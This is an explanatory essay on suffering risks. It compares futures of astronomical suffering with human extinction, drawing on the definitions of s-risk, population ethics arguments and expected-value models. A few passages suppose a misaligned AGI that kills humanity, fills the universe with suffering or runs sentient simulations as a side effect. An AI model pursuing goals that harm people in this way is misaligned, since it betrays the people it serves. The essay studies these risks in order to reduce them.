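# Are there futures worse than human extinction, and could strategic conflict bring them about?

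## What is an s-risk, and is it always worse than extinction?

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk that the future will contain suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. The idea grew out of research on humanity's long-term prospects, which had mostly focused on extinction. Extinction would end every human project and prevent any good lives that might have come later. But no one would suffer in an empty universe, while a great many could suffer in some conceivable futures. For example, a civilisation might spread across the galaxy and treat its workers, animals or software as badly as people now treat battery hens. People who have thought hard about such futures disagree about whether any of them would be worse than no future at all, and whether the danger is real enough to act on.

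### Two definitions

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's 2016 definition of s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Max Daniel's definition, in the Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), requires "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", in an amount that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Daniel says an s-risk would be about as severe for each individual as factory farming but would affect far more individuals.

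Althaus and Gloor define "significant" relative to the suffering one should expect the future to hold anyway, while Daniel compares against all the suffering on Earth to date. If that past suffering is one unit, and the future, averaged over the ways it might go, holds a million units, then an event that adds a thousand units easily passes Daniel's test. It arguably fails the relative test, because it adds only 0.1% to the expected total. If the expected total were ten units, an event that added five would be highly significant by the relative test but would hardly count as "vast" by Daniel's. Both definitions count only suffering, so happiness elsewhere does not offset it.

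### Bostrom's grid

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out and leaves no successors. Existential risk is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the term its standard meaning, applied it in *Existential Risks* (2002) to any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent world tyranny could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived it. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys four broad approaches to defining the term, one of which equates existential catastrophe with human extinction.

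In 2002 Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they would affect (scope) and how badly they would affect each one (intensity). Intensity had only two levels, endurable and terminal, and terminal included both death and a lifetime in prison, so nothing could rank above death. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he redrew the grid with finer steps. For a single person, severity ranged from the loss of one hair (imperceptible) to a stolen car (endurable) to a fatal crash (crushing), and scope ranged from one person to nearly all future generations. Extinction is crushing and "pan-generational". Bostrom added one more step in brackets beyond the end of each axis, "hellish" for severity and "cosmic" for scope. He explains in a note that on some theories of value there are states much worse than death or nonexistence, and gives horrible incurable diseases as an example,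 but doesn't elaborate.

Daniel placed s-risks in that unexplored corner, at the largest scope and the largest severity, which is why he calls them the worst existential risks. But they fit Bostrom's labels only loosely. Bostrom uses "cosmic scope" for a catastrophe that would destroy the potential of every region of space within our reach to produce intelligent beings. A physical accident that sterilised all those regions would qualify, even if it hurt nobody for more than an instant. Daniel has in mind sentient beings across the universe who go on living and suffer.

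Defining existential risk as lost potential does not distinguish a future worth nothing from one worth less than nothing. Bostrom uses the term "flawed realisation" for a future in which humanity reaches mature technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. His examples include a wealthy world of machines without consciousness and a world of minds far less happy than they might have been. A world of torment would also count as a flawed realisation, but of these futures, only the world of torment is plausibly worse than extinction.

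S-risks and extinction risks can also overlap. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* (ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish) illustrates each combination of the two categories with a misaligned AGI, an artificial general intelligence whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

| | Extinction | No extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | The AGI kills everyone, then simulates many alien civilisations that suffer | The AGI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
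| **No astronomical suffering** | The AGI kills everyone | The AGI keeps humans as pets, which stunts their growth without immense suffering |

The suffering can start after humanity dies out, in minds that are not human. So calling a future "worse than extinction" requires a baseline, and the natural one is an extinction after which nothing suffers.

### Where the definition and the slogan come apart

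Daniel's definition requires a minimum amount of suffering but doesn't limit how much happiness can exist alongside it. In a passage that the Foundational Research Institute revised in 2019, he gives the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. The prospect of such a future is an s-risk because the suffering is astronomical. But it may not be an existential risk, because someone could regard this universe as the fulfilment of humanity's potential.

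A future is net-negative if its bad contents outweigh its good ones. Whether Daniel's universe is net-negative depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Suppose an empty universe scores zero. If a region of suffering is as bad as an equal region of happiness is good, Daniel's universe scores 3 − 1 = 2. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the score is zero, and if it counts for more than that, the score is negative. Some moral views reject such trade-offs altogether, and on those views the happy three quarters may not offset any of the suffering.

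The proportions can be far more lopsided than Daniel's. Bostrom gives 10³⁴ years of biological human life as a lower bound on what the accessible universe could support. If one in a billion of those years contained severe suffering, there would be 10²⁵ bad years, more than a hundred trillion times the 70 billion or so land animals that, on DiGiovanni's figures, people killed for meat in 2020. That would be far more suffering than humans and their livestock have gone through so far, although hundreds of millions of years of wild animal life make it harder to compare with all of Earth's past. The other 999,999,999 years in every billion could still be good. Plenty of people would prefer this future to an empty universe and would also badly want to reduce the suffering in it.

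Another term covers outcomes that are worse than extinction by definition. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, used "hyper existential catastrophe" to mean some kind of hell scenario. He granted that a big enough risk of one could justify accepting slightly more existential risk to avoid it. Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, describes a hyperexistential risk as a "fate worse than death". For him, the term covers any AGI whose results are worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. Pablo, Gertler and Leo, in *Hellish existential catastrophe*, use Bostrom's adjective for much the same thing, and add that the negative value must be astronomical.

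These outcomes overlap heavily, but not completely, with s-risks. According to ignoranceprior and colleagues, arguably every s-risk is hyperexistential, since a universe tiled with severe suffering would likely be worse than death. That seems right for a universe with nothing else in it, but it does not follow for Daniel's universe, which is mostly happy. An outcome can also be worse than extinction without being an s-risk. If the last ten thousand people on Earth lived through decades of unrelieved misery under a tyrant and died childless, many would call that worse than a quick extinction, yet it would add very little to the suffering that has already occurred on Earth.

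### What could cause one

Writers on the subject usually sort s-risks by cause. DiGiovanni follows a typology that Tobias Baumann published in 2018:

- **Incidental** s-risks are side effects of some other large project. A civilisation might run detailed simulations of evolution, for instance, in which the simulated animals can feel.
- **Agential** s-risks involve intentional harm, as when a vengeful ruler gains control of powerful technology.
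- **Natural** s-risks come about without anyone's intervention. The suffering of wild animals is the model, and the worry is that a future civilisation could relieve such suffering on a huge scale and never makes it a priority.

How an s-risk is classified depends on who did what. If settlers carry wildlife to other planets without considering how the animals will fare there, DiGiovanni counts the resulting suffering as incidental.

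The word "agential" may suggest sadism, which Daniel thinks accounts for only a tiny part of the problem. He considers it very unlikely that anyone will build an AI to create suffering, and he worries more about accidents. The first sentient programs might be unable to communicate, so their makers might cause them to suffer without noticing. Or a machine built to make paperclips might run sentient simulations to learn more about paperclip production. This second example is in tension with Yudkowsky's view, which treats a universe of paperclips as the point at which outcomes are no worse than death. Yudkowsky reasons that most simple goals would lead a powerful system merely to kill us, and that a hyperexistential catastrophe is much less likely because the system would have to single out particular states of very low value. He adds that he hopes this is so. His reasoning is persuasive for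 deliberate harm but weaker for side effects, since a machine can cause suffering without representing it as bad.

Daniel's remaining route is conflict, which he introduces with an episode of the TV series *Black Mirror*. Matt's job is to make digital copies of people work as virtual butlers. When one of them, Greta, refuses, Matt speeds up time for her so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this to break her will and make her a compliant butler, not because he wants her to suffer for its own sake. The suffering in the story is on much too small a scale to be an s-risk, but it shows how someone might inflict severe suffering as a means of getting his way. On Baumann's scheme this belongs with the agential risks, because Matt harms Greta on purpose. The game-theoretic arguments mainly concern agential risks.

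### The vocabulary of games

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends partly on what the others do. Daniel's general description of conflict, in which agents compete for a shared pie and end up destroying part of it, fits a very small game. Two settlers claim the same valley. Each can insist on taking most of it or give way. If both give way, they split it evenly, and if both insist, they fight. The table gives the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each settler values each result, with settler A's first.

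| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A insists** | 8, 2 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In each of this game's two simple equilibria, one settler insists and the other gives way, and each settler prefers the equilibrium in which they insist. The even split is not an equilibrium because either settler could move from 5 to 8 by insisting, and neither is the fight, since each would rather give way and get 2.

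Suppose now that they must choose at the same moment, and that A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B will insist. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Insisting is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−10) = 6.2 to A, and giving way is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, so A should insist. If the chance is 30 per cent, the values are 2.6 and 4.1, so A should give way. The two options are equally good at 20 per cent. There is therefore another equilibrium, in which each settler insists one time in five and they fight one time in twenty-five, even though both have reasoned correctly and neither wants to fight.

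To do better, A could announce in advance that she will insist. B has little reason to believe her, because if B insisted anyway, she would do better to give way. A can solve this problem with a *credible commitment*, which binds her later conduct in a way that B can see and has reason to believe. She could do this, perhaps, by handing the decision to an agent whose orders she cannot revoke. B then has to choose between 2 and −10, and gives way. But B can also make such a commitment, and if both settlers bind themselves to insist before learning what the other has done, they are certain to fight.

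The table lists payoffs only for the players. If the settlers burn down villages while they fight, the villagers' suffering affects those payoffs only to the extent that a settler cares about it. An equilibrium is a prediction about what the players will do, and their actions can be terrible for everyone else.

### Three claims that people run together

The phrase "worse than extinction" can stand for any of these claims:

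1. Some possible future is worse than extinction.
2. The outcome of a given s-risk is worse than extinction.
3. Reducing s-risks deserves priority over other ways of helping.

Anyone who would prefer an empty universe to one of unbroken torment already accepts that some possible future is worse than extinction. A single example is enough to establish this claim, however improbable the example is. Bostrom comes close to making it when he remarks that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. Judging whether a particular future is worse than extinction also requires knowing what it contains besides suffering and how its happiness weighs against its suffering, as Daniel's mixed universe shows.

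Even if s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is not necessarily the top priority. Daniel illustrates this with a deliberately flawed argument that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, and so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. He says the first premise is false on nearly any set of values because it ignores how probable a risk is, how much anyone can do about it, and how many people already work on it. Trying to prevent s-risks would make no sense if their probability were zero or if nothing could reduce them. Daniel thinks they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst of them are much less likely than human extinction.

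The case for prioritizing s-risks can be made without claiming that their outcomes are worse than extinction. Someone who thinks Daniel's mixed universe is splendid on balance would still prefer it without the suffering, and preventing that suffering might take relatively few resources. DiGiovanni's argument for priority rests on three premises, none of which involves a comparison with extinction: that we ought to focus on the long-term future and can predictably improve it, that reducing intense suffering is among the top moral priorities for that future, and that the most effective way to reduce it is to focus on preventing the worst plausible outcomes.

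We have to compare s-risks with extinction when an action changes the chance that humanity survives. Daniel gives the example of disaster shelters, which may make extinction less likely but, to a first approximation, don't change how the future goes if humanity survives. Building them therefore makes both good and terrible futures more likely, so it matters a great deal whether any of those futures are worse than extinction.

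## On which moral views is some future worse than no future?

A world of universal torment is worse than an empty one according to nearly every moral theory that can compare a future with no future. The theories differ on whether a mostly happy future that contains some torment is also worse than an empty one.

### Where the zero comes from

An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) applies a range of axiologies to complete histories of the world that share the same past but differ in whether humanity dies out by some date. An extinction that leaves nothing sentient behind adds nothing good or bad to that past, so it makes sense to score it at zero. A future scores above zero if the history that includes it is better than the one that ends in that extinction, and below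 zero if it is worse.

Human extinction might leave other animals alive. Mogensen, who counts every being with moral standing, points out that an engineered pandemic that wiped out humans would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals. The comparison would then have to include animals' welfare both in the future where humans survive and in the one where they go extinct.

The comparison above is between whole histories, so it avoids the objection that existing can't be compared with not existing. According to that objection, a person who never exists has no welfare at all, not even a welfare of zero, so it seems confused to say that anyone is better or worse off for existing. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, agrees that merely possible people lose nothing by never being born. He thinks the absence of their good lives is an impersonal loss, meaning that the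 history of the world contains less value even though no one is worse off. Bad lives likewise make a history worse, even if no one is worse off than if they had never existed. Da Silva finds it implausible to deny that, other things equal, we should choose extinction now over a million years of lives not worth living.

In *A good exit*, Handfield states a principle called "Better-without": if everyone in a population would fall below a sufficiently low level of well-being, it is better that the population not exist. He leaves open whether creating such people harms them.

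The objection still has force for anyone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse *for* someone. On that view, if existence and non-existence are incomparable for each person, a world of newly created people in torment is no worse than an empty one. Handfield calls theories of this kind "indifferent" and thinks they deserve more credence than they usually get. But they imply that the value of the outcome gives us no reason to avoid creating a planet of people in agony. That seems a good reason to give up the principle, at least as a complete account of what makes outcomes worse.

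### States that people rate as worse than death

Health economists give some states of health negative scores. The EQ-5D questionnaire describes a person's health in terms of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, so the questionnaire can describe 3,125 states. Full health scores 1, being dead scores 0, and a state that people regard as worse than being dead scores below 0.

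The current UK scale comes from *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026). According to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 1,200 adults were interviewed in 2023, and each valued ten health states by trading length of life against quality. The worst state was valued at −0.567. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, has used this scale since August 2026. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied it to a 2017 survey of 7,169 adults, of whom 1.2 per cent scored below zero. The survey covered only private households, not communal establishments.

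A negative score can express a strong judgement. *New methods for modelling EQ-5D-5L value sets* describes respondents who would rather die now than live for ten years in full health followed by ten years in the state being scored. The method records this answer as −1, the lowest score it allows, though some of these respondents might have gone lower if the interviewer had offered more healthy years to give up. Other respondents never give a score below zero, even for the worst state on the list.

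These surveys don't establish exactly when a state becomes worse than death. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, found that 5.1 per cent of states had negative values on their scale for England, whereas more than a third did on the older UK scale. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, propose that a state becomes worse than death when its severity passes a threshold that differs from person to person. Cheng and colleagues also note that critics question whether such answers can support comparisons between people. The surveys do show that the idea of a life stage worse than nothing is an ordinary one. However, each respondent is asked about ten years of her own life, which leaves open how to add up the lives of a whole population.

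### Four futures and four views

Suppose the future could contain a trillion lives. On an invented scale, a happy life is worth 10, a mildly bad life −2 and a life of torment −100. There are four possible outcomes. In the first, humanity goes extinct before any of these lives begin. In the second, 99 per cent of the trillion people are happy and 1 per cent are in torment. In the third, all of them are in torment. In the fourth, all of them have mildly bad lives.

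Symmetric total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare and gives a unit of suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, here 2, from each life's welfare before adding, so a life has to be better than just worth living to improve the world. A third view counts only the lives that are not worth living. The fourth is a lexical threshold view, on which no amount of other people's well-being can outweigh suffering beyond a certain depth. The table uses a simple version that ranks futures first by how many lives of torment they contain, and by total welfare only to break ties. The other columns give scores in trillions.

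| | Symmetric total | Critical level of 2 | Only bad lives count | Lexical threshold (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1st |
| **99% happy, 1% in torment** | +8.9 | +6.9 | −1 | 3rd |
| **Everyone in torment** | −100 | −102 | −100 | 4th |
| **Everyone mildly badly off** | −2 | −4 | −2 | 2nd |

All four views rank universal torment last. They also rank the mildly bad future below extinction, so a future can be worse than extinction without containing any torment. The first two views rank the 1 per cent case above extinction. The other two rank it below, but differ on whether ten billion lives of torment among happy people are worse than a trillion mildly bad lives.

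The total utilitarian verdict on the mixed future depends heavily on valuing a life of torment at −100. That future has 99 happy lives for every life of torment, so a total utilitarian will prefer extinction if one life of torment is worse than 99 happy lives are good, which on this scale means a value below −990. Two total utilitarians can therefore disagree about the mixed future because one thinks torment is far worse than the other does. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the welfare of the worst off, may prefer extinction at a less negative value than total utilitarians do.

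The score also depends on the critical level. If that level were 9 instead of 2, the mixed future would score −0.1 trillion. Even at 2, a trillion lives worth 1 each would score −1 trillion, although every one of them would be worth living. Mogensen illustrates this with a future that the economist Robin Hanson has described, in which copies of scanned human brains do most of the work, each lasting only minutes or hours. Lives that short would probably fall below any plausible critical level, so this future would be a catastrophe on the critical-level view, though a total utilitarian might welcome it.

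On a few theories, a future of universal torment isn't always worse than no future. Average utilitarianism ranks histories by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so adding people in agony improves a history whose average is even lower. Philosophers mostly treat this as a reason to reject the theory, but other people may be less sure. When Mogensen and some colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations, they tended to approve of adding miserable people if this raised the average, though they tended to disapprove when the question was abstract. Another exception is a narrow form of perfectionism, which values the development of human capacities. Nobody can develop a capacity to less than nothing, so this theory has no negative scores and doesn't count torment as bad in itself. It seems better suited to be part of a theory of value than the whole of one. Mogensen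 thinks any minimally plausible moral outlook must allow that extinction would be better if a high enough proportion of future lives would be horrible.

### Outcomes that cannot be ranked

The third column is a crude version of a popular idea, the *procreation asymmetry*, which holds that adding a miserable person makes the world worse but adding a happy person doesn't make it better. Many philosophers have thought that the asymmetry favours extinction. They argue that some future people are bound to be miserable, and that the happiness of the others adds no value.

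Mogensen shows that this is too quick, using an argument that starts from work by the philosopher John Broome. Suppose Ann has a life worth 5. If adding Bob at 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding Bob at 6, then those two larger worlds must be equally good. But the world with Bob at 6 is better, since it is better for Bob and the same for Ann. So "neutral" can't mean "equally good". Defenders of the asymmetry do better to say that a world with an extra happy person is *incomparable* to the world without them, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

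Incomparability has an odd consequence when good and bad lives arrive together:

| | Ann | Bob | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1** | 5 | – | – |
| **World 2** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **World 3** | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 2 is not worse than World 1, because it only adds lives worth living. World 3 is plausibly better than World 2, because the same people exist and Cara gains more than Bob loses. If World 3 were better than World 2 but worse than World 1, World 2 would also have to be worse than World 1, and it isn't. So World 3 is not worse than World 1, even though Bob's life in it isn't worth living. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can keep bad things from making a world worse.

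The same reasoning might show that the future with 1 per cent in torment is not worse than extinction. On the asymmetry, a future of a trillion people whose lives are all worth 1 is not worse than extinction. If it would be better for those same people that 99 per cent had lives worth 10 and the rest were in torment, then the mixed future isn't worse than extinction either. Many people would reject that trade, because it puts ten billion people in agony so that others whose lives were already tolerable can be happy. Whether the mixed future is worse than extinction on the asymmetry therefore depends on how much suffering we would accept for some people to benefit others, when all of them will exist in any case. This reasoning doesn't apply to universal torment, which contains no good lives to offset the bad ones.

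Mogensen uses a parallel argument to show that greedy neutrality also applies to good things, so that adding a life worth living can cancel out an improvement elsewhere. People who accept the asymmetry may therefore be unable to say that even a very good future would be better than extinction.

Incomparability differs from a tie. If the mixed future were exactly as good as extinction, sparing one person from torment would make it better than extinction. If the two are incomparable, we might spare a million people and still be unable to rank the result against extinction, though we could say that it is better than the original future. So someone who cannot say whether humanity's survival would be good can still have firm views about which kinds of survival to work for.

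A ranking that leaves some futures incomparable can also lead to bad choices. Suppose someone finds extinction incomparable both with a future in which 1 per cent are in torment and with one in which 1.1 per cent are. She could swap the first future for extinction, and then extinction for the second, without choosing anything she ranked lower than what she had. She would end up with more torment and no benefit in return.

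### From one life of torment to a lexical threshold

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives the lexical threshold view from five principles, each of which he finds plausible to some extent, so the view can rest on argument rather than brute conviction. He doesn't claim that we should accept the conclusion.

Three of the principles concern the structure of the ranking:

- **Completeness:** for any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
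- **Transitivity:** if a first population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- **Separability:** adding the same people to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result.

The other two are about good and bad lives. One is that the *Reverse Repugnant Conclusion* is false. Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion excellent lives. The reverse is that a large enough population of lives *almost* worth living would be worse than ten billion people in unrelieved agony. Many people find this very hard to believe, so Mogensen assumes that some number of tormented lives is worse than any number of lives almost worth living.

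His remaining premise is that enough bad lives can always outweigh good ones. However happy a group of people is, adding them to the world makes it worse if we also add enough people at any given negative level of welfare, even one just below zero.

The proof first shows that if ten billion tormented lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, then so is a single tormented life. Suppose a single tormented life is not. Then, by completeness, it is at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, say a million. If a second tormented life is added to both sides, separability implies that two tormented lives are at least as good as one tormented life plus a million slightly bad ones. The remaining tormented life can likewise be exchanged for another million, so by transitivity two tormented lives are at least as good as two million slightly bad ones. Repeating this step shows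 that ten billion tormented lives are at least as good as ten thousand trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the premise that they are worse than any number.

Next, suppose we start with any world, including an empty one, and add any number of blissful lives, along with enough slightly bad lives to make the whole addition a change for the worse. Replacing all the slightly bad lives with one tormented life makes things worse again, as we have just seen. So the starting world is better than the same world with any number of blissful lives and one tormented life added. On this argument, an empty future is better than one with a galaxy of happy people and a single person who suffers badly enough.

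### What each escape costs

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up at least one principle. Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Average utilitarians give up separability, but on views like theirs, the value of creating people may depend on lives we can't affect. Parfit objected to such views on the grounds that research into ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

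Completeness is easier to doubt, for the same reasons that make it attractive to say some outcomes are incomparable. But even without completeness, some fixed number of tormented lives would be enough to make a blissful future worse than none, because the second half of the proof still works if we replace the single tormented life with whatever number we started from. Mogensen cites an estimate that we should expect 10²⁸ future people. If the fixed number were ten billion, each person's chance of a tormented life would have to be less than one in a billion billion to keep the expected number of such lives below it.

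We could instead accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as total utilitarians do. In the table's units, ten billion lives of torment and 500 billion mildly bad lives each total −1 trillion, so one more mildly bad life would make the second group worse than the first. Some specialists don't find this repugnant. I expect most newcomers to resist it, though so many bad lives are hard for anyone to imagine, and our intuitions about such numbers may be unreliable.

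On a middle position, large numbers of slightly bad lives are never worse than the ten billion in agony, but aren't always better either. Mogensen shows that if we hold this position and think that adding a life not worth living always makes things worse, we must give up completeness. If we keep his other principles, it also follows that a future with enough torment is not at least as good as extinction, however many blissful lives it contains, so we still can't say that extinction would be a tragedy in that case.

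The last option is to hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. *Lexical total utilitarianism*, for example, gives each life two numbers, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for lesser pleasures and pains. It adds up each number across all lives and ranks futures by the first total, using the second only to break ties. Suppose a flourishing life is (1, 0) and a slightly bad life is (0, −1). One flourishing life and a trillion slightly bad ones add up to (1, −1 trillion), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0). Torment can reduce the first total, but enough flourishing lives can still outweigh it.

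Rejecting the disputed premise is perhaps the most attractive way to avoid this conclusion, but it would justify creating a trillion people who would each have been slightly better off unborn, for the sake of a single flourishing life. Whether we accept the premise also affects how we judge the present world. Mogensen mentions the nearly nine billion chickens that American farms raised for meat in 2007, and fish such as trout, which may produce 20,000 young, almost none of which survive to breed. If these animals have lives only just not worth living, the premise implies that enough of them would outweigh the best human lives. An optimist who rejects the premise can deny this, however many such animals there are.

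### Does the conclusion favour extinction?

Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of the lexical threshold view is that it appears to favour human extinction, or the extinction of all sentient life. Somebody in the future will almost certainly have a terrible life, so it would seem better if no one else were ever born.

He offers two ways to soften this implication. The threshold might be suffering so extreme that we can't be confident anyone will ever experience it. The view also only ranks outcomes, so we might have duties to preserve humanity that don't depend on the ranking. He still expects many readers to find the implication unacceptable.

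Magnus Vinding points out in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* that the view compares terrible lives only with good lives, and not with other bad things such as killing, violations of rights or the frustration of people's deepest wishes. Someone could hold that happiness never makes up for torment and still think it would be dreadful to kill everybody. If people died out because they all chose not to have children, these other evils might be absent, and Vinding thinks extinction of that kind might not be bad at all.

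He also gives empirical reasons. Humanity might abolish suffering, or reduce the number of wild animals that live badly. If all sentient life died out and later evolved again, hundreds of millions of years of wild-animal suffering might follow, with nobody to relieve it. Someone who accepts the lexical threshold could therefore want humanity to survive so that it can prevent torment.

Vinding is right that the view doesn't entail that extinction would be best all things considered. But his reply does little to change how the view compares the two outcomes. If we hold fixed how extinction comes about and know that the future will contain torment, no number of happy lives can outweigh that torment and make survival better. Only other evils, or torment prevented elsewhere, could outweigh it. Many people will find this as hard to believe as the claim that extinction would be desirable.

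Vinding answers that their intuition may be unreliable. Evolution may have given us a bias towards continued existence almost no matter what it involves, and people may confuse the badness of an empty world with the badness of death. He also objects that Mogensen calls the implications of the lexical view "disturbing" but doesn't say the same about the implications of rejecting it. Rejecting it means accepting that enough happiness elsewhere would make up for any torment, however extreme.

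Stories may not settle the matter either. In Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child and they don't want to be complicit. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, he no longer feels that her suffering outweighs that happiness. Vinding objects that the child's suffering is far milder than the worst possible suffering, and that in Mogensen's version we would have to destroy an existing city to save her. He suggests it would be fairer to imagine an empty world and consider whether to create the city and the child together.

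### Reasons to go on that don't depend on total welfare

So far the case for survival has mostly rested on the happiness of future people. Da Silva argues that if extinction is bad because it prevents that happiness, then it isn't bad in itself, and large enough benefits to people already alive could make up for it. He imagines a salesman from another galaxy who offers everyone a pill that raises them to the highest possible level of flourishing but makes them infertile, and everyone agrees to take it.

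Suppose the pill would raise eight billion people from lives worth 10 to lives worth 1,000. The gain is 7.92 trillion, the same as the value of 792 billion future lives at 10. A total utilitarian should take the pill if fewer people than that would otherwise follow, and refuse it if more would. Da Silva concedes that, given human biology, the gap between our lives and the best we could have is probably too small to make up for losing millions of years of history. But his example shows that a history with an early extinction could be better than one in which humanity survives and has a good future.

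Other reasons for survival are *partial*, meaning they depend on our own attachments. Handfield thinks these are the most powerful reasons. Many of our projects need later generations to carry them on, and the last generation's would be cut short. He models a generation's well-being as the sum of private goods, which it enjoys by itself, and shared goods, which it gets from its successors' efforts.

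The two kinds of good can conflict. Suppose the present generation has private goods worth 10 and would gain another 5 if a new generation continued its work, but conditions are so grim that the new generation would have a well-being of −20. Having children would raise the present generation's well-being from 10 to 15 but lower the total from 10 to −5. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict, and thinks our descendants are almost certain to face it if they last long enough. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and in the very long run no part of the universe will have enough usable energy to support good lives. The last generations would then have strong reasons of their own to have children, even though it would be impartially better if they didn't.

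Handfield doubts that the survival of the species is valuable for its own sake, as some people believe. He compares a large population that lasts a short time with a small one that lasts much longer, where each life in one is matched by an equally good life in the other. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history. Human achievement gives a better reason to continue, but only while there is more to achieve. If our best work is behind us, a perfectionist might even prefer that we stop before a long decline, as some boxing fans wish Muhammad Ali had skipped his last fights.

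A conservative in the philosopher G. A. Cohen's sense has a different reason to oppose extinction. She wants to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them, and humanity might be one of those things. Handfield replies that this reason can be outweighed and will not grow stronger as conditions worsen. Mogensen adds that Cohen's attitude is meant for things that are valuable on the whole. If humanity's future held so much suffering that extinction would be better according to total utilitarianism, that would be strong evidence that humanity was no longer valuable on the whole.

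These reasons could lead someone to choose survival in the 1 per cent case despite a negative total. They are much weaker in the case of universal torment, where the projects and people worth preserving would probably be gone. Handfield worries more about the cases in between. He expects each generation to feel strongly that it has a stake in continuing, which may keep people from noticing when it would be better to stop.

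## How do the two risks rank once probabilities are counted?

Even if a terrible future would be far worse than extinction, it might be so much less likely that a donor would do more good by spending her next pound on preventing extinction. To compare the two risks, she has to estimate how good or bad each future would be, how likely each is now, and how much her money would change those chances.

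### What a small change in each risk is worth

Suppose the future can go in one of three ways. Extinction, after which nothing sentient remains, scores 0. A good future scores G, and a terrible one scores −B. Let e be the chance of extinction, and s the chance that the future is terrible if humanity survives. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − e) × [(1 − s)G − sB]

where the part in square brackets is the expected value of survival. An effort that lowers the chance of extinction by a small amount d moves that much probability from extinction to survival, so it gains

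d × [(1 − s)G − sB]

An effort that lowers s by an amount t makes no difference if humanity dies out. If humanity survives, it replaces a terrible future with a good one with probability t. The gap between those two futures is G + B, so the gain is

(1 − e) × t × (G + B)

Suppose the terrible future is as bad as the good one is good (B = G), the chance of extinction (e) is 10 per cent, and the chance of a terrible future given survival (s) is 1 per cent. Lowering e by d then gains 0.98dG, and lowering s by t gains 1.8tG, so s-risk work does more good if t exceeds about 0.54d. For example, lowering s from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent would be worth more than lowering e from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. The smaller reduction can do more good because avoiding the terrible future improves the outcome from −G to G, while avoiding extinction improves it from 0 to roughly G.

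It doesn't follow that survival is bad. Survival has negative expected value only if sB is larger than (1 − s)G, which means that B/G has to exceed (1 − s)/s. With s at 1 per cent, the terrible future would have to be more than 99 times as bad as the good one is good. Below that ratio, both kinds of work improve the future in expectation, and the dispute is about where the next unit of effort should go. (On a lexical threshold view no finite B is large enough, so people who hold one will reject the calculation.)

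The formula for s-risk work assumes that the probability taken from the terrible future goes to the good one. That may be too generous, because preventing torment might leave a future that is merely empty or dull. If that future scores 0, the gain is only (1 − e)tB, and in the example t would have to exceed 1.09d. If B were a hundredth of G, t would have to exceed about 110d.

Many s-risks would also leave the future much better than extinction. In the earlier example of a trillion lives, the future with 1 per cent of people in torment scored 8.9 trillion on the symmetric total view, and a future in which everyone is happy would score 10 trillion. If the mixed future has a 1 per cent chance of happening, preventing it gains only 1.1 trillion, and s-risk work does more good in expectation only if t is at least about ten times d.

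### When effort removes a share of each risk

Comparing the two risks per percentage point also favours s-risk work, perhaps unrealistically. The example has ten percentage points of extinction risk to remove, but at most one point of s. Eliminating extinction risk altogether would gain 0.098G, more than five times the 0.018G from eliminating the terrible future.

It may be more natural to assume that a given effort removes the same fraction of whichever risk it addresses. S-risk work then does more good if B/G exceeds e/s − 1. In the table, the chance of extinction stays at 10 per cent.

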